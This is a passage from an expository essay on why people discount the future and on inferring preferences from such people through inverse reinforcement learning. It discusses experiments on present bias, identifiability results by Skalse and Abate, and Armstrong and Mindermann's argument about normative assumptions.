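An unknown risk doesn't make Ada change her mind either, since on day 7 she still wanted to wait for the firm's $80. But uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can change her mind. Suppose each promise has a 15 per cent chance of failing every night, and the $80 due on day 8 has a 10 per cent chance of arriving on day 1 instead. On day 0, the $70 due on day 7 has an expected value of 0.85⁷ × 70, or about $22. The $80 has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.85 × 80 + 0.9 × 0.85⁸ × 80, or about $26, so she plans to wait for it. If it still hasn't come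 by day 7, its expected value is 0.85 × 80, or $68, so she takes the $70. An observer who didn't know about the possible early payment would think she had given in to temptation.

Uncertain interest rates have a similar effect on how money should be discounted. Said reports a result by Farmer and Geanakoplos that if interest rates drift at random in a certain way, the right discount function for money is roughly hyperbolic at long delays. This gives investors a good reason to use discount rates that fall with delay, but it concerns what money will earn, not how much anyone cares about next year.

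### A blurred view of the future

A driver sees a pothole ahead, thinks it is small, and brakes too late. We wouldn't conclude that the driver cared less about the jolt because it was in the future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) uses this example to introduce a model in which perfectly patient people act as if they discount the future.

Suppose Ada is deciding whether to buy a ticket for a concert t months away. Its true utility to her is u, which she doesn't know. She imagines the evening and gets an estimate s = u + ε, where ε is random error that averages zero. The error's variance grows with the delay, and is vt. From experience she knows that outings have an average utility of m, with variance V. A good statistician in her position would not take s at face value. She would move it towards the average, and move it further the noisier it was. With normally distributed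 errors and utilities, her best guess is

m + D(t)(s − m), where D(t) = 1/(1 + at) and a = v/V.

If m is zero, her guess averages D(t)u over many such evenings, just as a hyperbolic discounter's valuation would. If a is 0.1, a concert worth 10 units will seem worth about 5 from ten months away and about 2.5 from thirty months away. But if somebody could convince her that the concert was worth 10, she would value it at the full 10 despite the delay.

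The resemblance breaks down when the average isn't zero. Suppose a typical outing is worth 4. From ten months away, the concert worth 10 now looks like 7 on average, but a dull dinner worth 2 looks like 3. Real time preference would shrink both values, whereas poor foresight makes the dinner look better from a distance. (This may be familiar to anyone who has accepted an invitation months ahead.)

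Gabaix and Laibson derive other predictions that distinguish the two. Their agents discount less when they know the subject well, are more intelligent or have more time to think, and discount more when they are distracted. They change their minds as the date approaches and they foresee the outcome more clearly, but they never want to bind themselves in advance, because they don't expect to be tempted. Some evidence fits these predictions. In an abstract task on a screen, monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent a second, but the same monkeys discounted very little when the task resembled foraging. In another study, explaining to older workers the benefits of claiming their state pension later reduced early retirement one year later by four percentage points.

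These findings are suggestive, but an impatient person who learns to resist impatience by thinking harder would behave in much the same way. The model also fits decisions about concerts and careers better than the choice between $70 today and $80 tomorrow, which requires little forecasting. Gabaix and Laibson say that poor foresight can exist alongside ordinary discounting. Poor foresight can explain a lot of impatience about complicated consequences, but only a little about simple ones.

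### Reward per minute

For an animal looking for food, time spent waiting is time not spent finding more. Suppose a bird repeatedly gets a choice between a small meal at once and a larger meal after a delay t, and a further time T always passes before the next choice. To eat as much as possible per minute, it should value a delayed meal of size r as highly as an immediate meal of size x if

x/T = r/(T + t), so that x = r/(1 + t/T).

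That is hyperbolic discounting again, with k = 1/T, in a creature that cares only about its total intake. If T is 20 seconds, taking one berry now gives 1/20 = 0.05 berries a second. Waiting 30 seconds for three berries gives 3/50 = 0.06, so the bird should wait. It shouldn't wait for two berries, which would give only 2/50 = 0.04.

Animals come close to this ideal when they decide whether to pursue a single item of food or leave it. But when they choose between a small meal soon and a larger one later, they take the small one too often. They may be ignoring part of the time T between choices, which would make quick meals look better than they are.

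The goal of maximising reward per minute explains less about people's choices in experiments. Ada can read, work or sleep while she waits for her $80, so the wait doesn't stop her from earning anything else. That goal therefore gives her no reason to take $70 today, unless she misapplies a forager's rule.

### Caring as an effort

Some recent models put the difficulty in caring about the future. Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, describe an agent who has to make an effort to put herself in the place of her future selves. She chooses her own discount function, picking the weights D(t) that make

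the sum of D(t)u(x_t) minus the sum of the costs φ_t(D(t))

as large as possible, where φ_t is the mental cost of giving weight D(t) to the period t. Higher weights cost more, and the cost of raising a weight is at least as great for later periods.

For example, let the effort required for next year be 10D². If next year's pleasure is worth 6, Ada chooses the D that maximises 6D − 10D², which is 0.3. If it is worth 12, she chooses 0.6. So she is more patient about larger rewards, as people in experiments usually are. Noor and Takeoka add the assumption that her total effort is limited. She can then make choices that no fixed D(t) allows. She might prefer $300 in two years to $100 now, but change her mind when both options also include $200 next year, because thinking about the $200 leaves her less effort for the $300.

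Noor and Takeoka write that their agent faces no uncertainty but has "a difficulty in caring about the future". She knows what next year's pleasure will be like and still gives it less weight, so poor foresight can't explain her choice. Yet she would give every year full weight if caring took no effort. Her time preference is real at the moment of choice but rests on a limitation, rather like the failure of imagination that Ramsey blamed for discounting. This fits the evidence Noor and Takeoka cite that people are more impatient while doing another mental task and less impatient after imagining particular events in their own future.

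Wang (2025), in *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, starts from limited attention. Each reward in a sequence gets the weight

w_t = d_t e^(u_t/λ) / (the sum of d_s e^(u_s/λ) over all periods s),

where d_t is an ordinary discount factor, u_t is the utility of the reward in period t, and λ now controls how strongly attention follows the larger rewards. The weights add up to 1, so anything that attracts attention takes it away from something else. This can explain an odd experimental result. People are less likely to choose "£100 today" when the experimenter calls it "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", presumably because the zero makes them think about a date when they get nothing.

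Wang treats attention as changing an existing discount factor, so the model doesn't deny time preference. But its formula produces discounting even if we set every discount factor d_t to 1. A single reward of utility u that follows n empty periods gets the weight 1/(1 + ne^(−u/λ)), which is hyperbolic in n. If u/λ is 2, the weight after seven empty periods is about half. So a patient person who merely spread their attention over the wait would appear to discount future rewards.

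### Delay arithmetic without the delay

Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, offered 13,629 people in 61 countries choices about money in local currencies. They found the familiar departures from exponential discounting consistently across the sample. So the pattern isn't peculiar to American students, but it could still be a widespread mistake rather than a preference.

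Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, devised a way to tell mistakes from preferences. They gave 500 people two sets of 18 tasks. In one set, people said how much money, received sooner, they would value as much as, for example, $50 in 12 months. In the other, the $50 would "shrink" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time, and people would get what was left immediately. That leaves $30.64, which is the right answer however patient someone is.

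In the tasks without delay, people valued sums too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many, just as they do with short and long delays. With real delays, their annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. Without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra shrinkings, 86 per cent as much. People who gave low values in one kind of task also tended to give low values in the other (correlation 0.34).

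In a further experiment, 645 people also said how sure they were of their answers, and answered some questions twice. When they were fully certain and consistent, their discount rates fell with delay only a tenth as fast as when they weren't. Another 302 people saw amounts or dates written as arithmetic, such as "(4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12" dollars for $40. This made their choices more hyperbolic.

This is strong evidence that most of the hyperbolic shape, at least for money, comes from difficulty with the calculation. It is much weaker evidence about why people discount at all. Those who were sure of their answers still discounted, almost exponentially. Enke and colleagues chose 4 per cent because it matched the monthly discount they had estimated for real delays. That compounds to 39 per cent over a year, far more than most people could earn in interest. They had also asked people to assume that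 payment was certain. But the sums were hypothetical, and people may have been thinking about what they would do with the money, so we can't read the 39 per cent as a discount on utility.

People do seem to treat today as special, if only slightly. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months into the future, the annual discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points. In the tasks without delay, the matching change raised it by about 4 points, so the calculation can't explain the fall.

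### Working now or next week

Economists often describe this special treatment, which they call present bias, with the weights 1, βd, βd², βd³ and so on. If β (beta) is below 1, it reduces the weight of everything later than now by the same proportion, on top of discounting at a steady rate.

Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang combined 81 estimates of β from 62 papers in 2021. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, and the overall figure was 0.87 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. But Enke and colleagues got a β of 0.85 when they applied the usual method to their shrinking sums, which involve no delay and so no impatience. An estimate that relies on the shape of the discount curve could therefore be nearly all error. Estimates also depend on how people are asked. Taisuke Imai and colleagues reviewed 220 estimates from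 experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates, and for money these are often close to 1.

Unpleasant work is a better test than money because nobody can borrow or save it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, followed about a hundred people in California for several weeks. They had to transcribe blurred Greek letters and play a dull version of Tetris, and could divide the work between two dates a week apart. They made this choice in advance, and again when the first date arrived. On the day, they put more of the work off. The estimates of β were about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money. People who postponed more work were also keener to bind themselves to their earlier plan, which Gabaix and Laibson's patient but short-sighted agents would never want to do. (Confused answers can create a false demand for such commitments, so this isn't decisive.)

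Risk doesn't seem to be the cause either. Experimenters often let people make many choices and then carry out one at random, so each choice probably won't count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and included a choice that was certain to count. Workers chose either two days ahead or just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to count. If people wanted immediate relief only because later relief might not come, removing uncertainty should have made them more patient.

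A more ordinary explanation is that people expect to be less busy or tired than they turn out to be, but such poor foresight can't explain most of the change that Cerrone and colleagues (2026) found. Their online participants chose to do 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and had predicted a drop of 10 per cent. They may still have expected, correctly, to find work harder on the day, so the experiment narrows down the cause without proving that it is nearness itself.

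### Pain sooner and pleasure later

People sometimes prefer to have good things later and bad things sooner. In a 1987 study, the economist George Loewenstein asked students how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice. They would pay more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in the distant future than to avoid an immediate one. Later, Gregory Berns and colleagues gave 32 people real shocks to the foot and let them choose between different voltages and delays. Most wanted to get the shock over with, and some accepted a stronger shock to avoid waiting for a weaker one.

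These people don't necessarily give the future extra weight. Suppose a shock causes Ada 10 units of pain and she discounts a week's delay by a factor of 0.9. Waiting would also cause her 2 units of dread. The delayed shock then counts as 9 + 2 = 11, so she takes it now, even though her time preference favours waiting. Similarly, someone who discounts the future may still delay a kiss because they enjoy looking forward to it. Dread and anticipation can therefore hide time preference, just as risk and poor foresight can make people seem to have it.

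People sometimes prefer $10 now, $20 in a month, $30 in two months and $40 in three to the same payments in the opposite order, even though they could take the larger payments first and save them. In the experiments that Frederick and colleagues reviewed, estimates of the annual discount rate ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. These estimates vary too much for the studies all to be measuring a single fixed attitude to delay.

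### Distant times or distant people

People also seem to discount the lives of future generations. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) write that people consistently feel less responsibility and moral concern for others the further in the future those others live. But Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) note that we see people in the distant future as strangers as well as distant in time, and that we imagine distant futures less vividly.

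Greene thinks social distance matters, rather than distance in time. He discusses an example from Tyler Cowen and Parfit in which you learn that you must die of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Someone who discounts future lives would have to say that a victim in 1522 should have mattered much more to Cleopatra than one in 2022. Greene thinks it more likely that she would have been equally indifferent to both, and that she might have given up her dessert for a future queen but not for a commoner.

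Psychologists can measure social distance by asking someone to rank the hundred people closest to them, and then to choose, for example, between $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given rank. The amount people will give up falls along a hyperbola as the other person gets more distant, much as it does with delay. Greene cites studies suggesting that time affects sharing only because it makes people seem less close. He adds that people show less time bias, or none, when they judge what happens to someone else.

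That last claim is less well supported. Greene and colleagues (2021) looked for the same difference in the bias toward the future that Dolores shows, and didn't find it. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung (2023) holds that we do care more about other people's near future than their distant future. This seems plausible for people we love, since a parent may well be relieved that a child's operation is next year and not tomorrow.

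To separate the two kinds of distance, we need cases where only one changes. Suppose Ada's daughter is about to sleep for 200 years in Greene's stasis chamber, and Ada can spare her an hour of pain either just before she sleeps or just after she wakes. She will be just as much Ada's daughter when she wakes. If Ada is indifferent between the two, then distance in time isn't why she cares less about strangers in the future.

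Like discounting for kinship, Greene's view implies that concern should level off once everyone is a stranger. Studies of how people value lives saved at different dates find lower annual discount rates at longer delays. This fits Greene's view, but it could also be explained by hyperbolic time preference or by people's general insensitivity to the length of a delay. Social distance is the more natural explanation of Cleopatra's attitude, but it doesn't explain why Ada neglects her own teeth.

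### How much is left for delay itself

The extra weight people give to the present when making choices about work is the best candidate for genuine time preference. It persists when the consequences are certain, and people largely anticipate it. A β of 0.89 reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now by only about a tenth, and some of that reduction may reflect temporary reluctance or fatigue.

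The case for a steady discount over longer periods is weaker. Errors in calculation explain most of the decline in people's discount rates for money as delays lengthen, but they don't explain why the average rate is high. Part of that rate must come from people's plans for spending the money and from their doubt that they will be paid, which instructions can't fully remove. Nobody has measured how large this part is. Limited empathy with their future selves could account for the rest. People would then really be giving later pleasures less weight, but not because of the delay itself. After allowing for all this, the remaining annual rate could be zero.

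Ada faces 6 units of pain at the dentist's this month or 10 next year, so she will wait only if she gives next year's pain a weight below 0.6. With a present bias of 0.89, next year's pain would count as 8.9 units. Even with 0.66, the average for rewards other than money, it would count as 6.6. Both are more than 6, so she would go this month. If she still puts it off, she probably has another reason, such as not having pictured next year's appointment very clearly.

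## Inferring preferences from people who discount the future

To guess why Ada puts off the dentist, we combined what she does with a theory of how people choose. AI researchers have automated this kind of guess. Preference learning means inferring what someone wants from their choices, ratings or statements, and inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known way to do it from choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it, in three steps:

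1. Record the situations a person faced and what they did in each.
2. Assume a link from preferences to choices, which researchers call a behavioural model.
3. Search for the reward function under which this model makes the recorded choices most likely.

Most behavioural models assume that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. A common model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/σ), where Q is the expected discounted value of the action and everything that follows it, and σ measures how erratic the person is. When σ is close to 0, the person nearly always picks the best action.

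Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, but economists had been doing much the same since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to a new policy, while AI researchers want a goal they can give to a machine. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

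### One choice, two explanations

Suppose Ada and Ben each choose 1 unit of utility now over 2 units tomorrow. Ada is certain she would get the 2 units, but her discount factor is 0.45 a day, so they are worth 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 to her. Ben's discount factor is 0.9 a day, but he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of losing the reward overnight, so it is also worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 to him.

Watching them make this choice repeatedly won't tell us which is which, because if σ is 0.1 for both, each takes the single unit about 73 per cent of the time. To tell them apart, we have to change the situation. If we remove the risk, and Ben believes us, the 2 units are now worth 1.8 to him but still 0.9 to Ada. Ben will then almost always wait, while Ada will take the 1 unit as often as before. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on which neighbour they are watching. After seeing the person wait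 once, the observer would give odds of nearly 4 to 1 that it is Ben. After five waits in a row, the odds would be about 700 to 1.

Ben's doubts may be unfounded. Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the promised reward has always arrived, a learner built on this assumption will infer that Ben discounts as steeply as Ada. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that don't estimate the environment's probabilities still rely on this assumption implicitly. Researchers can also assume they know the reward and infer people's beliefs. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis players by assuming that a server wants only to win the game.

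### Bonuses that cancel out

Now suppose we know how someone discounts and what they believe, and have watched them for so long that we know exactly how often they take each action in each state. Many reward functions still fit. Assign any number h(s) to each state s, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r(s, a) + d × (expected h of the next state) − h(s).

Say h is 5 for being in a café and 0 everywhere else, and d is 0.9. Walking into the café now earns a bonus of 4.5, and whatever the person does next carries a penalty of 5. Discounted to the moment of entry, that penalty is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two changes cancel. Every plan from a given starting point changes in value by the same amount, so the person behaves as before. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if we know the discount factor and the environment, we can infer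 everything about the reward function from behaviour except a term of this kind.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless while the world stays the same. If the world changes, the bonuses may no longer cancel, and two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can make different predictions. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learned its rewards in a city and could fail on country roads.

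Economists usually get round this by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang set the reward for abandoning a story at zero. That seems reasonable for a reading app, but Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit the data perfectly. In the extreme case, a learner could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. These rewards would fit any behaviour, much as a utility of 1 for whatever the agent does fitted the three swaps, and they imply that the person never has a reason to look ahead. Still, sensible assumptions sometimes work. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and correctly predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

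### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

So far we have assumed that people carry out their plans, apart from random slips. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day violates this assumption. A learner that treats smoking as the smoker's considered choice will predict the smoker's behavior well but infer the wrong values.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that allows for such people. It compares many possible agents, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how erratic they are and how steeply they discount. Some don't discount at all. The others discount hyperbolically, with weights 1/(1 + kt), and are either naive (they expect to stick to their present plans) or sophisticated (they correctly foresee their changes of mind). The learner initially assigns equal probability to every value of each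 trait, within fixed limits, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each kind of agent is, given what the person did.

The tasks were small maps with streets, two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting up close but disappointing overall. On one map, Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to the other branch, which was nearer to where she started. The learner infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

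Beth takes a longer route to the café that doesn't pass the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop is on her route and closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner allows for both explanations.

On a third set of maps, the same person eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. The learner assigns a 59 per cent probability to this person preferring the café. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as an error.

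Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the characters knew the area and had previously favoured the café. This group rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 people got no such background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. In each case, their three most common explanations were also the learner's top three. A further 50 people judged the three-map case, and 54 per cent said that the person preferred the café.

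That last figure is a share of people and the learner's 59 per cent is a degree of confidence, so the two are not directly comparable, even though they are close. The margin of error was 7 points, so the people may have been evenly split. More importantly, the characters were drawings with no actual preferences, so no guess about what they wanted could be correct. The experiments show that the learner's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses.

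Other researchers have since modelled more ways that people fall short of perfect rationality. Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan allowed for mistakes that come from planning in stages. William Hoiles and colleagues modelled people for whom attention takes effort, using comments on YouTube videos as data.

### The unused gym membership

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked how much anyone could learn about a person like Alice, even with unlimited data. Their main example is a gym customer, whom we can call Cleo. She can buy a membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. Her rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home, and her discount function is D(t) =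 1/(1 + t).

At the sales desk, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to Cleo, so she wants to buy the membership and exercise. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she wants to go home. If she is naive, she buys the membership and doesn't use it. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and goes home without buying. If she is what Skalse and Abate call resolute, she sticks to her original plan and exercises. So someone who goes home without buying may have Cleo's preferences and be sophisticated, or may not care about fitness at all.

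Knowing that the customer is naive, and knowing her exact discount function, isn't enough either. We can invent another naive customer, Dev, who discounts as Cleo does but has different rewards:

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Dev likes having a membership card and dislikes exercise, which does nothing for him. Buying is worth 1 to both Cleo and Dev at the desk, and exercising is worth −1 to both once they are inside, so they behave identically and make mistakes equally often. But if neither discounted the future, Cleo would exercise, for a total of 13, while Dev would still buy the card and go home without exercising.

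Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. It arises in any environment where the person's choices affect what happens next and every episode eventually ends, and for any two discount functions that give different weights to the next step. For every reward function, there is a second one that produces the same behaviour as the first under one of the discount functions but different behaviour under the other. A learner who knows exactly how Cleo discounts may therefore be unable to tell what she would do if she discounted less, or not at all. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to help her get what she wants in the long run.

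### Assuming the wrong discounting

A learner that wrongly assumes Cleo discounts exponentially will misjudge her preferences in a predictable way. An exponential discounter who is going to leave without exercising knows this when she buys the membership, so she must be buying it for its own sake. With the value of going home fixed at 0, the learner will infer that buying the membership is itself worth 1 to Cleo, whatever discount factor it assumes.

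Nobody seems to have worked out how bad such errors can get in general. Skalse and Abate leave it as an open problem. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an online post introducing this line of research, asks whether the inferred rewards would be mostly right or would "degrade completely".

More is known about learners that correctly assume exponential discounting but get the rate wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no standard behavioural model can guarantee an error below 0.5. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had shown that the best policy for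 the inferred rewards may not be the best for the true ones.

An example shows how a tiny error in the discount factor can do so much damage. Suppose Ada's discount factor is 0.9, but a learner assumes it is 0.89. She can press a button that gives her a reward of x today and y tomorrow. From how often she presses it, the learner correctly infers that pressing is worth 1 to her, so it looks for rewards that satisfy x + 0.89y = 1. Her true rewards, 1 today and 0 tomorrow, fit this equation, but so do 891 today and −1,000 tomorrow, since 891 − 890 = 1. If the learner settles on the second pair and someone later corrects the discount factor to 0.9, the calculated value of pressing becomes 891 − 900 = −9. A machine that used those rewards and the corrected factor to help Ada would keep her away from a button she likes.

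The theorem describes the worst case, which depends on reward functions like this one, with huge gains and losses that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that we might avoid the problem by ruling such functions out, as long as we don't rule out the true one. The same worst case arises if the learner is slightly wrong about the chances of different outcomes. A mistake about σ doesn't cause this problem, because it only scales the inferred rewards up or down.

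### Learning the discounting as well

Because it is risky to assume a discount factor, it would be better to learn it from the same data, which is possible if we know something else about the rewards. In 2020 Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed that we can infer the discount factor from choices if people have rational expectations and the rewards meet certain restrictions. For example, we may know that two situations give the same rewards today and differ only in what they lead to. If a person chooses differently in them, the difference must come from the weight they give to the future.

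*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Its two algorithms find a common reward function and a discount factor for each expert that together reproduce the experts' behaviour. Assuming a shared reward function suits experts doing the same job, such as doctors treating the same disease, but it suits people in general less well, because those who differ in patience usually also differ in what they like.

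We can also try to learn how preferences lead to choices without listing possible biases in advance. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes one method that starts with a flexible model of a nearly rational planner and adjusts it until it reproduces the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational. Starting from a nearly rational planner is also an assumption, and it may fail for someone who makes large mistakes.

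Recent work has mostly made inference faster and extended it to larger problems. In 2025, for instance, Enoch Kang and colleagues published a method that uses neural networks and needs no model of the environment, but they still have to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise, or on telling whether those people choose badly because they can't plan or because they have false beliefs.

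### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we would need these assumptions even if we had enough data and preferred simple explanations. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns R into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The pair explains the person if p, applied to R, produces exactly the person's behaviour. They suppose that we already know what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help.

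For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, even if only by ignoring the reward function. Suppose Ada wants either a biscuit today or two tomorrow, and can either take today's or wait. Suppose also that there are four possible planners, one that always takes today's biscuit, one that always waits, one that does what Ada wants and one that does the opposite. Pairing each planner with each of the two things she might want gives eight pairs, which we treat as equally likely. Ada then takes today's biscuit. If she wanted it, her planner either always takes or does what she wants. If she wanted to wait, her planner either always takes or does the opposite. Two pairs remain for each possible want, so the two wants are still equally likely and we have learned nothing about which one she has.

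In many other fields, researchers escape this kind of result by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Whatever the true pair is, a program for it becomes a program for the person's behaviour if we add an instruction to apply p to R. And from a program for the behaviour, a few more instructions give us any of these explanations:

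- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do anything but that, and always fails.

So these absurd explanations are nearly as short as the shortest possible explanation. It is just as easy to reverse both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation. Under the reversed explanation, Cleo, the would-be athlete, hates being fit and is bad at avoiding it.

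The word "nearly" is open to some doubt. If every extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely, so a few instructions could matter. But how many bits they take depends on the programming language, and nothing about Ada determines which language to use. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations we would consider reasonable are much longer than the absurd ones. Their best evidence is the amount of detail in human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of those people would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

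Perhaps we could determine the planner by assuming that people make the best use of their limited brains in the conditions their ancestors faced. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard to carry out, and that it equates human goals with what evolution selects for.

### Some ends are likelier than others

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about the planner, the reward function or both that observation alone can't supply. They call these normative assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish.

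The philosopher David Lewis had reached a similar view of how we understand each other. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Part of his answer was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter presumes that Karl's beliefs and desires are roughly what would be reasonable for someone with his history. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis explained that an interpretation must do more than fit a person's behaviour, because perverse combinations of beliefs and desires fit it too. An interpreter should presume that Karl wants a long life, not that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks.

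Lewis thought that principles like this help to determine what Karl's desires are. A learner needs only the weaker claim that some desires are more likely than others. Ada puts off the dentist although it will hurt more next year. She may give next year's pain half weight. She may give it full weight but be unable to make herself go. Or she may enjoy pain, in which case waiting makes sense without any discounting or weakness of will. A content-neutral model rightly allows even the last explanation, but a learner that treated all three as equally likely would judge people poorly.

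So a model of rational agents can permit every preference, but anyone who uses it to learn what people want has to start by treating some planners and preferences as more likely than others. In the biscuit case, suppose we give a 70 per cent chance to the planner that does what Ada wants and 10 per cent to each of the others. Once she takes today's biscuit, the chance that she wanted it rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But odds on planners can't distinguish Cleo from Dev, because they are equally naive and discount in the same way. If we take the customer for Cleo, we do so because we think more people want to be fit than want a membership card for its own sake.

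These odds are guesses about people, like a descriptive modeller's restrictions, and not substantive requirements. Evidence can change them as long as none of them is zero. A learner that gave no chance to Garfield's dislike of Monday pain would never discover it, no matter how many operations he moved from Monday to Tuesday.

It is harder to settle where the odds should come from. One source is the evidence on human discounting, which suggests that a learner should consider doubt or poor foresight a more likely explanation than steep pure time preference. But psychologists got that evidence by interpreting their subjects' behaviour, so it already depends on assumptions about what explains behaviour. People also differ in these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which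 people disagreed about which of two choices was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

With reasonable prior probabilities, we can learn a lot about a person's preferences from well-chosen data. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that we can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing them in two environments where the probabilities of what follows each action differ enough. This assumes we know how they discount and they choose well apart from random slips.

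Changing the delays as well as the risks helps us learn the discounting itself. Here are four people who all take 1 unit today over 2 tomorrow, and who all value the 2 units at 0.9. We ask each of them two more questions on the same day:

| Person | 1 on day 7 or 2 on day 8? | 1 today or a guaranteed 2 tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts exponentially by 0.45, sees no risk | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 |
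| Discounts by 0.9, sees a 50% risk every night | Takes the 1 | Waits |
| Discounts hyperbolically with k = 11/9, sees no risk | Waits | Takes the 1 |
| Discounts by 0.9, sees a single 50% risk that nothing promised will ever come | Waits | Waits |

Neither question alone is enough to tell the people apart, but each person gives a different pair of answers. The guarantee works only if people believe it, and it is hard to check whether they do from records of everyday life.

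Commitments give further evidence. The hyperbolic discounter in the table will change her mind on day 7, and if she foresees this, she may pay to restrict her later choices. The person who sees a single risk has no reason to do this, because an offer of 1 unit on day 7 would show that the promise was good. Beth's detour was a commitment. But we can't infer from a lack of commitments that someone isn't tempted. Cleo wouldn't pay to bind herself when she is at the sales desk, because she fully expects to exercise.

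Cleo's regret would help more. A month later she probably wishes she had used the gym, while Dev is still pleased with his card. But regret can mislead too, as it would with Callender's weekend spender. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions.

We can learn as much about people's preferences from how they reach a decision as from the decision itself. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and think the odds favor her. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think his confident play means he has the tens. If we could see that she had calculated from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money.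 With a real person, we would first have to work out which processes in her brain were about the cards and which were about Bob.

Speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers it. A planner that reverses everything Cleo wants could reverse her apologies too. A learner must already assume that people usually mean something like what they say before it can treat her regret as evidence that she wanted to exercise.

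## Should a system that learns from people adopt their time preference?

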